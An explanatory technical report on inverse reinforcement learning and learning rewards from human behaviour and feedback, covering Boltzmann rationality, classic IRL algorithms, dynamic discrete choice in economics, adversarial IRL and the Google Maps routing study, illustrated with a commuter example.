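# Inverse reinforcement learning with a human in the loop: inferring rewards from behaviour, and how subjective they are

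## What does it mean to infer a reward from a person in the loop?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. An IRL algorithm takes in behaviour and returns a reward function, which scores each situation or action by how good it is for the person acting. Engineers use IRL to give robots, driving systems and route planners an objective that nobody managed to write down by hand, and economists use closely related methods to estimate what consumers want.

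In the simplest arrangement, someone records a person's behaviour and the algorithm runs on the recording later. In other systems, the person reacts to what the system does as it learns. For example, the wearer of a powered exoskeleton repeatedly reports which of two settings felt better. In both cases, the inferred reward depends partly on the person and partly on what the observer (the human or program doing the inferring) assumed about how people choose.

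### The forward problem and the inverse one

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, which say how likely each next state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$;
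- a reward function $r(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. For someone driving to work, the state might be the current junction and the time, and the actions might be the possible turns. The transition probabilities account for traffic, and the reward might decrease with every minute of driving and increase with a view of the river.

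A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from following a policy, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most methods for solving it use the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and choosing well from then on.

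Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: letting a machine learn a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. The observer has the states, the actions and some demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a person took in them, but not the reward. Ng and Russell recognised that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Every IRL algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

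### Why not just copy the person?

Imitation learning skips the reward and fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this needs no assumption that the person acts well. That is an advantage, so a method that gives it up should offer some other benefit.

An inferred reward can still apply when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks close a driver's usual road. A policy copied from the driver reproduces their habits at familiar junctions but offers little guidance on an unfamiliar detour. A reward that weighs travel time against river views can rank detours nobody has driven. Ng and Russell called the reward, as opposed to the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's 2018 introduction, *Learning from humans*, adds the practical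 reason that writing a driving reward by hand means listing every behaviour that matters and deciding exactly how much more important a pedestrian is than a stop sign. Inferring those weights from driving data avoids the guesswork.

Rawat and Rust describe two successful uses of IRL. A Google Maps project inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24% on its measure. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL. The other case concerns Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists could hardly tell from past data what a lower one would do. They instead inferred what car owners wanted from their choices under the high tax, and then computed how the same people would behave under other rates.

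An inferred reward is attractive because it can be reused when the environment changes, but this only works if it is close enough to the true reward. Two rewards can explain the same past behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so reusing the wrong one can lead to wrong predictions.

### The commuter who takes the scenic route

Ng and Russell's definition assumes optimal behaviour, and an optimal policy picks the single best action in each state unless there is a tie. People are less consistent. A commuter who can take a fast road or a scenic one to work might take the scenic one on 7 days out of 10. If the commuter is strictly optimal and the two roads are the same every morning, both roads must be worth exactly the same to them. That is hard to believe, and it would fit 9 days out of 10 just as well.

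So the observer needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to the person's choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } a)$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person approaches perfect reliability. The commute is over after one choice, so the value of each route is simply its reward. Dividing the probability of one route by that of the other gives

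$$\frac{P(\text{scenic})}{P(\text{fast})} = \exp\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{scenic}} - r_{\text{fast}})\big) = \frac{7}{3},$$

and taking logarithms, $\beta$ times the difference in reward equals $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If $\beta = 1$, the scenic route is better by 0.85. If $\beta = 5$, it is better by 0.17. The data cannot say which. Nor do they reveal what either route is worth on its own, because adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing.

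Ten mornings is also a small sample (a standard 95% interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 40% to 89%). After a thousand mornings at 70%, the observer would know the product quite precisely but would have learned nothing more about how to split it.

For some purposes, the split between $\beta$ and the reward difference doesn't matter. An app that recommends the better route will recommend the scenic one whether the difference is 0.85 or 0.17. The split matters when the difference has to be compared with something measured in fixed units. Suppose the observer knows from another source that each minute of driving lowers this commuter's reward by 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the scenic route could become 17 minutes slower before the two routes tied; with $\beta = 5$, they would tie after a little over 3 minutes.

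An observer who already knows how much reward a delay takes away can also estimate $\beta$. If roadworks add ten minutes to the scenic route and lower its reward by 0.5, a commuter with $\beta = 1$ would still drive it on about 59% of mornings, and one with $\beta = 5$ on only about 16%, so a few weeks of observation would distinguish them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward, meaning one the observer already knows. Mostly there isn't one. The common version of the formula sets $\beta$ to 1, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model, with $\beta$ usually a fixed constant for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

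Two different arguments lead to the same exponential formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who settles for good enough. Suppose the observer knows only how far the person's average reward falls short of the best available. Of all the choice patterns with that shortfall, the Boltzmann pattern assumes the least beyond it (it has maximum entropy), and $\beta$ falls as the shortfall grows. Our commuter falls short by an average of 0.25 a day if $\beta = 1$, and 0.05 if $\beta = 5$.

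The other argument, which Rawat and Rust trace through economics, does not assume that people fall short of the best choice. The commuter takes the best route every morning, but which route is best depends partly on passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. If those circumstances follow the bell-like Gumbel (or extreme-value) distribution, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann frequencies. Here $1/\beta$ measures how much the hidden circumstances vary, not how careless the commuter is.

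### From a recording to a loop

So far, the observer could be learning from a log of the commuter's past journeys, which its conclusions cannot alter. If the observer is instead a navigation app in the car, it proposes a route based on its current estimate of the commuter's reward. The commuter sees the proposal and its result, which also depends on traffic, and then follows the app, overrules it, or gives the trip two stars. That response changes the app's estimate, which changes tomorrow's proposal. Meanwhile, the commuter has formed a view of whether the app is worth listening to.

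"Human-in-the-loop network" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means a closed loop of person, learning system and environment in which each affects the others. "Network" refers to the whole loop, although the learning system is often itself a neural network.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also used more broadly. IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, an overview from the engineering association, applies it to any automated process in which a person supplies judgement or correction that the system cannot reliably produce. It distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who monitors the process and steps in only when something goes wrong. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that all reinforcement learning belongs under the heading, because people define the problem, guide the training, judge the result and decide where to deploy it, and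 because the usual framing of the field overlooks the human input and biases this introduces. Their argument is reasonable, but for inferring rewards it is more useful to distinguish cases by whether the person sees what the system does and can respond to it.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models the same three components (environment, learning agent, human) and treats the human as a function, possibly with memory and some randomness, that receives information and sends some back. It also makes the substantial assumption that the human knows roughly how the system will use the responses and is trying in good faith to help. A commuter who knows the app is learning might take the scenic road today mainly to teach it something, whereas a log of past journeys contains no trips made for that purpose. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey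 from a control engineering perspective, suggests that learning with humans in the loop might be the most daunting of the field's open problems. People are bad at specifying their objectives, so a machine has to infer them, and someone then has to work out what harm a crude inference does.

In assistive robotics, for example, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a robot tries one control policy after another on its user. It measures the physical outcome of each trial, such as energy spent, and asks the user whether the latest trial was better than the one before. One model learns which outcomes each policy produces for that user, and a second infers the user's reward over those outcomes. The two models together determine which policy to try next. New users may adjust their movements to the robot, so the same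 policy can produce a different outcome three hours later. In the simulations, this adaptation is 95% complete after 200 comparisons, or about 400 minutes of use.

Park and Collins infer $\beta$ along with the reward, but this only partly solves the commuter's problem. In their formula, too, each comparison depends on $\beta$ times a difference in reward, so separating the two depends on the designers' prior assumptions about each. Their evidence so far comes from 30 simulated users with program-generated preferences, so it cannot show whether real wearers choose as the model assumes.

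### Where the subjectivity comes from

Some of it is the person's own preferences. The commuter likes the river, while a neighbour with the same car and office has a child to drop off and takes the fast road every day. IRL should return different rewards for these two people, and a method that didn't would be useless for personalisation.

The person's errors also affect the inferred reward. Suppose that on the three fast-road mornings the commuter was half asleep and followed the car in front. Wide awake and with the same tastes, the commuter might have taken the scenic route on 9 days out of 10, and an observer using $\beta = 1$ would have put its advantage at 2.2 instead of 0.85. The lower figure reflects both the commuter's tastes and their tiredness. But the commuter may instead have had early meetings on those three mornings and made no error, and the observer can't tell which explanation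 is right. Rawat and Rust note that the economic models they survey attribute such variation to factors hidden from the observer, while an early Bayesian version of IRL treats it as a failure to optimise. Both approaches use the softmax form of the choice rule.

Then there is the observer's human model. $\beta$ is one choice within it, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting $\beta$ too high is particularly harmful, because the observer then takes unreliable behaviour for a precise statement of what the person wants. The shape of the model is another choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, in which people maximise a randomly disturbed version of their reward, as an equally plausible account of noisy choice. (With Gumbel disturbances this is the Boltzmann model again; with other distributions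 it isn't.) A cruder alternative gives the person a fixed chance of picking the wrong option, however much is at stake. The commuter's 7 days in 10 fit all of these perfectly:

| What the observer assumes | Inferred advantage of the scenic route |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice, $\beta = 1$ | 0.85 |
| Boltzmann choice, $\beta = 5$ | 0.17 |
| Normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1) on the difference between the routes | 0.52 |
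| A slip on 30% of mornings, whatever the stakes | Any number above zero |

In a loop, the observer's assumption can affect the data itself, whereas with a log file it affects only how the observer reads the data. Suppose the app assumes $\beta = 5$ and so estimates the scenic route's advantage at 0.17. One morning, a five-minute delay by the river reduces that advantage by 0.25, at the rate given earlier, and the app proposes the fast road. If it had assumed $\beta = 1$, it would still have proposed the scenic route. The commuter, half asleep again, goes along with the proposal, and the app records this as another choice of the fast road.

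## How does an algorithm turn observed behaviour into a reward?

Inferring the commuter's reward took one line of algebra because the commuter made one choice between two roads. On a longer trip, a driver makes dozens of turns, the value of each turn depends on the roads after it, and the reward may depend on time, hills and scenery. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly by fixing a specific fault in an earlier method.

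### Which rewards make the behaviour optimal?

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given controller is the best possible for some cost (a reward with the sign reversed). He studied linear systems with quadratic costs, which grow with the squares of the error and the effort. According to course slides from McGill (2024), Kalman solved the case with a single control input, and Boyd and colleagues characterised the general case thirty years later.

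Let $x$ be a boat's distance off course, and suppose the error grows at a rate equal to its own size unless someone steers, so that $\dot{x} = x + u$. A helmsman steers by $u = -kx$. If the cost is $q x^2 + u^2$, added up over time, the standard solution gives the best $k$ for each $q$, and inverting it gives $q = k^2 - 2k$. A helmsman with $k = 3$ must therefore have $q = 3$. One with $k = 1.5$ also brings the boat back on course, but the formula gives $q = -0.75$, which would reward being off course. No sensible cost of this form makes that helmsman's steering optimal, even though it works.

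Ng and Russell moved the question to Markov decision processes. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list of numbers $R$, one for each state. Suppose too that the observer knows the person's whole policy, and call the person's action in each state $a_1$. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads, so

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

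Here $P_{a_1}$ is the table of transition probabilities under $a_1$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action $a$ leads, on average, to more valuable states:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

This is one inequality per state for each alternative action. The observer knows everything except $R$, and the inequalities are linear in $R$, so a computer can search the permitted rewards with linear programming. But $R = 0$ satisfies them all, since every inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$. Any reward that is the same in every state also satisfies them, and multiplying a permitted reward by ten gives another permitted reward.

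To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the person's action beats the next-best action by the widest total margin. They capped the size of each state's reward and subtracted a penalty for large rewards, weighted by $\lambda$. Suppose a commuter drives the scenic road every morning. The condition then reduces to $R_{\text{scenic}} \ge R_{\text{fast}}$. With a cap of 1 and a small penalty, the method returns $+1$ for the scenic road and $-1$ for the fast one. With a cap of 10, it returns $+10$ and $-10$. The size of the preference therefore comes from the programmer's cap, since the behaviour shows only which road the commuter prefers. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the method returns zero for both roads.

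The condition also still assumes that the person never errs, although Martin notes in lecture slides that people solve the same problem in several ways.

### Matching the results without finding the reward

For many engineering purposes, a machine that does as well as the person would be enough, even if it learned a different reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on that idea. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the observer knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $w$. In driving, one feature might record whether the car is in the middle lane and another whether it has just hit something.

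A policy's feature expectations are the discounted feature totals it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The expected return of the policy is then simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the machine's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every $w$ of length at most 1. That includes the true $w$, which the observer never has to identify. The algorithm runs as follows:

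1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, the programmer either picks one policy from the collection or mixes several by drawing one at random at the start of each run.

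The algorithm can match the commuter who takes the scenic road on 7 mornings in 10 without finding a reward that explains the habit. In this example, the only feature is 1 on the scenic road and 0 on the fast one, so the commuter's feature expectation is 0.7. The first policy always takes the fast road, so its feature expectation is 0. Step 2 then returns a weight of $+1$, and the best policy for that weight always takes the scenic road, with a feature expectation of 1. No weight now makes the commuter better than both policies at once, so the widest margin is zero, at $w = 0$, and the algorithm stops. Using the scenic policy 70% of the time and the fast one 30% matches the commuter exactly. But neither weight accounts for the 7-in-10 habit, because under $+1$ nobody should ever take the fast road, and under 0 the roads are equal.

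Abbeel and Ng prove a guarantee about their algorithm's performance, and they say that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of one-tenth of the largest possible return, their bound is about 12,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and easier problems may need far fewer. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay comparing the method with a later proposal, describes the "reward" in step 2 as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. Step 4 then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert. Adversarial methods later turned this into an explicit contest between the classifier and the policy.

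### Allowing for imperfect choices

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) dropped the assumption that the person always chooses the best action. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with Boltzmann-rational choice probabilities:

$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r) \prod_{(s,a)} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a'))}.$$

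$Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the return under reward $r$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. There are usually too many candidate rewards to list, so a sampling algorithm draws them in proportion to their probability, which gives a spread of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

The zero reward now predicts that the commuter splits the mornings evenly, which gives the exact ten-morning record a probability of about 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 0.85 for the scenic road gives the same record a probability of about 0.0022. This is only a little over twice as high, so ten mornings are weak evidence against the zero reward, though a thousand mornings at the same rate would rule it out.

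The prior also affects the estimate. If the observer's prior for the advantage is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable advantage is 0.58 after ten mornings and 0.84 after a thousand, by which point the prior has almost no effect. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir identified Ng and Russell's margin method as a special case, in which the observer takes the most probable reward under a prior that favours zeros. Ng and Russell's penalty term acts as that prior.

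Bayesian IRL can give paths with the same reward different probabilities, depending on where the map branches. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally rewarding paths from A to B. Path 3 leaves A by its own road, while paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split later. At A, the two roads look equally good, so the model gives each 50%. Path 3 keeps its 50%, but the model splits the shared road's 50% at the later fork, giving paths 1 and 2 25% each. The percentages change on the return trip from B to A.

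### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single turns. Like Abbeel and Ng, they required the model's average feature counts to match the observed ones. Many distributions over paths do that. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which commits to nothing beyond the match. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

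$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature counts, $\theta$ the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are now equally likely, so each of the three paths gets a third.

That isn't always an improvement. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a fountain they pass, most drivers would think of them as one route, and an even split at A would be the better prediction. Still, the path model has a clear rule for what counts as an equal option, and it makes learning simple. The observer adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible, and the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment, is

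$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If drivers use more river road than the current weights predict, the river's weight goes up. If they use less, it goes down. For predictable environments the likelihood has no false peaks where this procedure could get stuck.

For the commuter there is one feature, 1 for the scenic road and 0 for the fast one. Its observed average is 0.7, and the model's prediction is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 1, the updates go like this:

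| Updates made | θ | Predicted frequency | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 |

The limit is $\ln(7/3)$, the same number the algebra gave, and it carries the same built-in assumption that $\beta = 1$.

A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and, for each road segment, sums $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all the ways of finishing the trip from there. Comparing these sums at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate how often a driver would cross each segment. Every update of $\theta$ needs both passes, so the method requires a lot of computation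 on large maps.

The 2008 formula also has to be approximated in unpredictable environments. Rawat and Rust explain that it is biased towards risk-taking there, because it counts randomness in the environment along with randomness in the person's choices. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choices.

The 2008 paper tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS for 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path by its miles of each road type, its turns and so on. After training on a fifth of the trips, the researchers predicted routes for the other 7,403, given only the start and end points:

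| Method | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust summarise this as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, but the figure is a share of distance. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts well, and assigning probabilities to whole paths does only slightly better than the turn-by-turn model, though the difference is statistically significant. Maximum-margin planning, a 2006 method that builds on Ng and Russell's approach, requires a reward under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart and colleagues point out that no such reward may exist when drivers are imperfect or the map omits something the drivers care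 about.

The learned weights describe the 25 drivers collectively, not any one driver. To express the weights in seconds, the researchers set the one for interstate driving to match a speed of 65 miles per hour, and every other weight is relative to it.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had most of this mathematics earlier. Their field is dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly from a short list of options while thinking ahead. In Rawat and Rust's account, McFadden derived the softmax formula for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In this report's notation, Rust's equations are

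$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a)), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big).$$

$V$ is a "soft" maximum over the options because the logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum used in ordinary planning. Rust derived it from hidden shocks with a Gumbel distribution. Ziebart and colleagues derived the same equations in 2010 by maximising causal entropy. The two literatures were so separate that, according to Rawat and Rust, another group derived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks again in 2024.

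IRL researchers mostly use the equations to find a reward that can train a machine to act well. Economists use them to make predictions, like the one about Danish car taxes, and to judge whether a change would leave people better off. The same data and fitted model can support opposite judgements about that, depending on how one interprets the randomness. Suppose the city closes the fast road, and take $\beta = 1$. If the commuter had good reasons for taking it three mornings in ten, as economists assume, the soft maximum falls from 1.20 to 0.85, a loss of 0.36 a day. If those mornings were mistakes, the closure prevents them, and the commuter's average reward rises from 0.59 to 0.85.

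Their computing methods overlap too. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm adjusts the reward in an outer loop and solves the planning problem again for each candidate in an inner loop, much as maximum-entropy IRL does. In 1993, Hotz and Miller instead estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data first. This first stage adds some statistical noise, but when the reward is linear in known features, it removes the need to solve the planning problem again at every step. IRL researchers have put more effort into problems with so many states that even one exact solution is infeasible.

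### Neural networks and an adversary

A weighted sum of hand-picked features cannot express a preference that depends on how the features combine, such as a driver liking the river road only in daylight. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The learning rule hardly changes. The difference between observed and expected visits to each state now determines which of the network's outputs to raise or lower, and the usual training procedure adjusts its parameters to do so.

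Computing the expected visits still requires a planning step and, in the original method, known transition probabilities. Adversarial methods draw samples instead, so they don't need to know these probabilities. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, trains two models against each other. A discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the person. The policy learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the person's. Training alternates between the two models until the discriminator's accuracy is no better than chance.

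This works as imitation, but it doesn't produce a usable reward. Suppose the policy starts by choosing each of the commuter's roads half the time. The best discriminator then gives a scenic trip a probability of $0.7/(0.7+0.5)$, or 0.58, of being the commuter's, and a fast trip 0.375. Once the policy has learned to take the scenic road 70% of the time, as the commuter does, both probabilities become 0.5 and the discriminator no longer shows which road the commuter prefers.

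Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by building the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The discriminator is given the probability that the policy $\pi$ takes each action, so its network only has to learn $f$. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts $f$ so that the discriminator can better tell the person's samples from the policy's. The second trains the policy on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. The $-\log \pi$ term rewards unpredictability, as maximum entropy does.

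For the commuter, the best $f$ against either the 50–50 or the 70–30 policy is $\ln 0.7$ for the scenic road and $\ln 0.3$ for the fast one. The scenic road's value is 0.85 higher, as before.

So $f$ recovers the reward up to a constant when there is only one choice to make, but generally not over a sequence of choices. At the end of training $f$ equals $\log \pi$, which (with $\beta = 1$) is $Q - V$, the amount by which an action's value falls short of the soft maximum. That quantity mixes the immediate reward with future value, which depends on the environment. For example, a turn may score well only because it leads to a bridge, and the score is wrong if the bridge closes.

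Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

$h$ is meant to account for future prospects, leaving $g$ as the reward. They proved that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if actions have predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and $g$ takes only the state as input. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. According to Rawat and Rust, the policy from plain adversarial imitation failed completely, while a robot retrained on the recovered reward learned a new crawling gait.

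Those conditions exclude a lot of human behaviour. For example, someone who dislikes left turns has a reward that depends on the action, so $g$ and $h$ can trade off against each other without changing the fit. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 application by Lee and colleagues in which subjects read serial fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers avoided the problem by assuming that quitting has zero reward. This let them separate how much a reader values the next episode from how much they value what may come later, but the accuracy of that separation depends on the assumption.

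### What Google learned from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) went back to explicit planning, treating the world's road network as a decision process with about 200 million states. An inferred reward suits routing better than a copied policy because a policy needs separate instructions for every destination. With a reward, Google can score each road segment once, store the scores and run a fast search whenever someone asks for a route.

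Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are individual adjustments, each for one piece of road. The researchers set aside a further 10 million trips for evaluation. For each one, they computed the highest-reward route and counted it as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. They compared the model with a baseline that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The reported 16–24% gain covers two results. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, tested in only nine metropolitan areas, they rose from about 45% to 56%, which the paper gives as a 24.1% gain.

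Exact matching is a strict test, since one different side street counts as a failure. The improvement for cars is smaller when measured by how much road the predicted and driven routes share. That score rises from 0.69 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect overlap.

The study's new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, assumes that a driver chooses probabilistically for the next $H$ road segments and then takes the best route from there. Several older methods correspond to particular values of $H$: maximum-margin planning to $H = 0$, Bayesian IRL to $H = 1$, and maximum-entropy IRL to unlimited $H$. The best setting was $H = 10$, which was more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70% faster. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest. That is plausible, but the experiment tested route prediction and doesn't show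 how drivers think.

The accuracy gain from limiting the horizon was also tiny. With the best reward model, the new algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. The paper calls both gains statistically significant and argues that its test was conservative, but the p-values (0.051 and 0.122) are above the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of reward model mattered much more. In the nine test areas, the new algorithm matched 45.5% of car routes with a linear reward, 46.3% with a neural network, and 50.3% with the network plus an adjustment for each road segment.

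Some of those adjustments have nothing to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road. The model fitted their behaviour by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This improves the directions, but it compensates for an error in the map and does not show that drivers prefer gated roads. The researchers acknowledge that, even after careful data cleaning, their model learns some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

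The trips also came from people using Google Maps in active navigation mode. Many of these drivers presumably followed the suggested route, so the model may have learned some of Google's earlier recommendations as if they were the drivers' own preferences.

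## How can a system learn from corrections and answers while it runs?

The algorithm received the Google Maps trips after they had ended, but a system that learns while it runs rarely gets a complete demonstration. Instead, someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, says which of two exoskeleton settings felt better, or grabs the steering wheel. All of these carry information about the person's reward, but the methods described so far only accept recorded trajectories as input.

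### Treating every signal as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a general recipe. The observer makes two assumptions about a signal. One is the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person was choosing from. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The observer needs $\psi$ because a reward function scores behaviour, and a push or a sentence has no score of its own. If the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, the probability of option $c$ under reward $r$ is

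$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(r \mid c) \propto P(r)\,P(c \mid r)$$

gives the observer's updated belief.

A comparison is the simplest case because the options are the two behaviours shown, and each option refers only to that behaviour. Suppose the observer considers only two equally likely possibilities, that the scenic road is better for the commuter by 0.85 or that the fast road is better by the same amount. The commuter picks the scenic road. With $\beta = 1$, that answer has a probability of 0.70 if the scenic road is better and 0.30 if the fast road is, so the observer's belief that the scenic road is better rises from 50% to 70%.

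Other signals need more guesswork about the options:

| What the person does | Options the observer assumes | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot | Every possible push | The planned path, bent through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or finishing the plan |
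| Rewards or punishes a run | Reward, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | Any path that fits the instruction |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have led to that state |

In the last row, the person may not be trying to communicate. If a carpet beside a paved path is pristine, a robot can infer that people have avoided the carpet.

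Because every signal gives the same kind of probability, the observer can multiply these probabilities together, with a separate $\beta$ for each type of signal. A robot could learn from demonstrations in the factory, corrections in the kitchen and a single press of the off button. In the paper's experiments on which type to request, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. The person's choice of signal can also be informative. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, this suggests that a correction could not have fixed the robot's plan.

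Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. The calculation can also be difficult. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that methods for combining signals need either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both requirements are inconvenient while a person is physically guiding the robot. If the observer is wrong about which options the person had, it can also infer a different reward from the same choice.

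### Learning from a push

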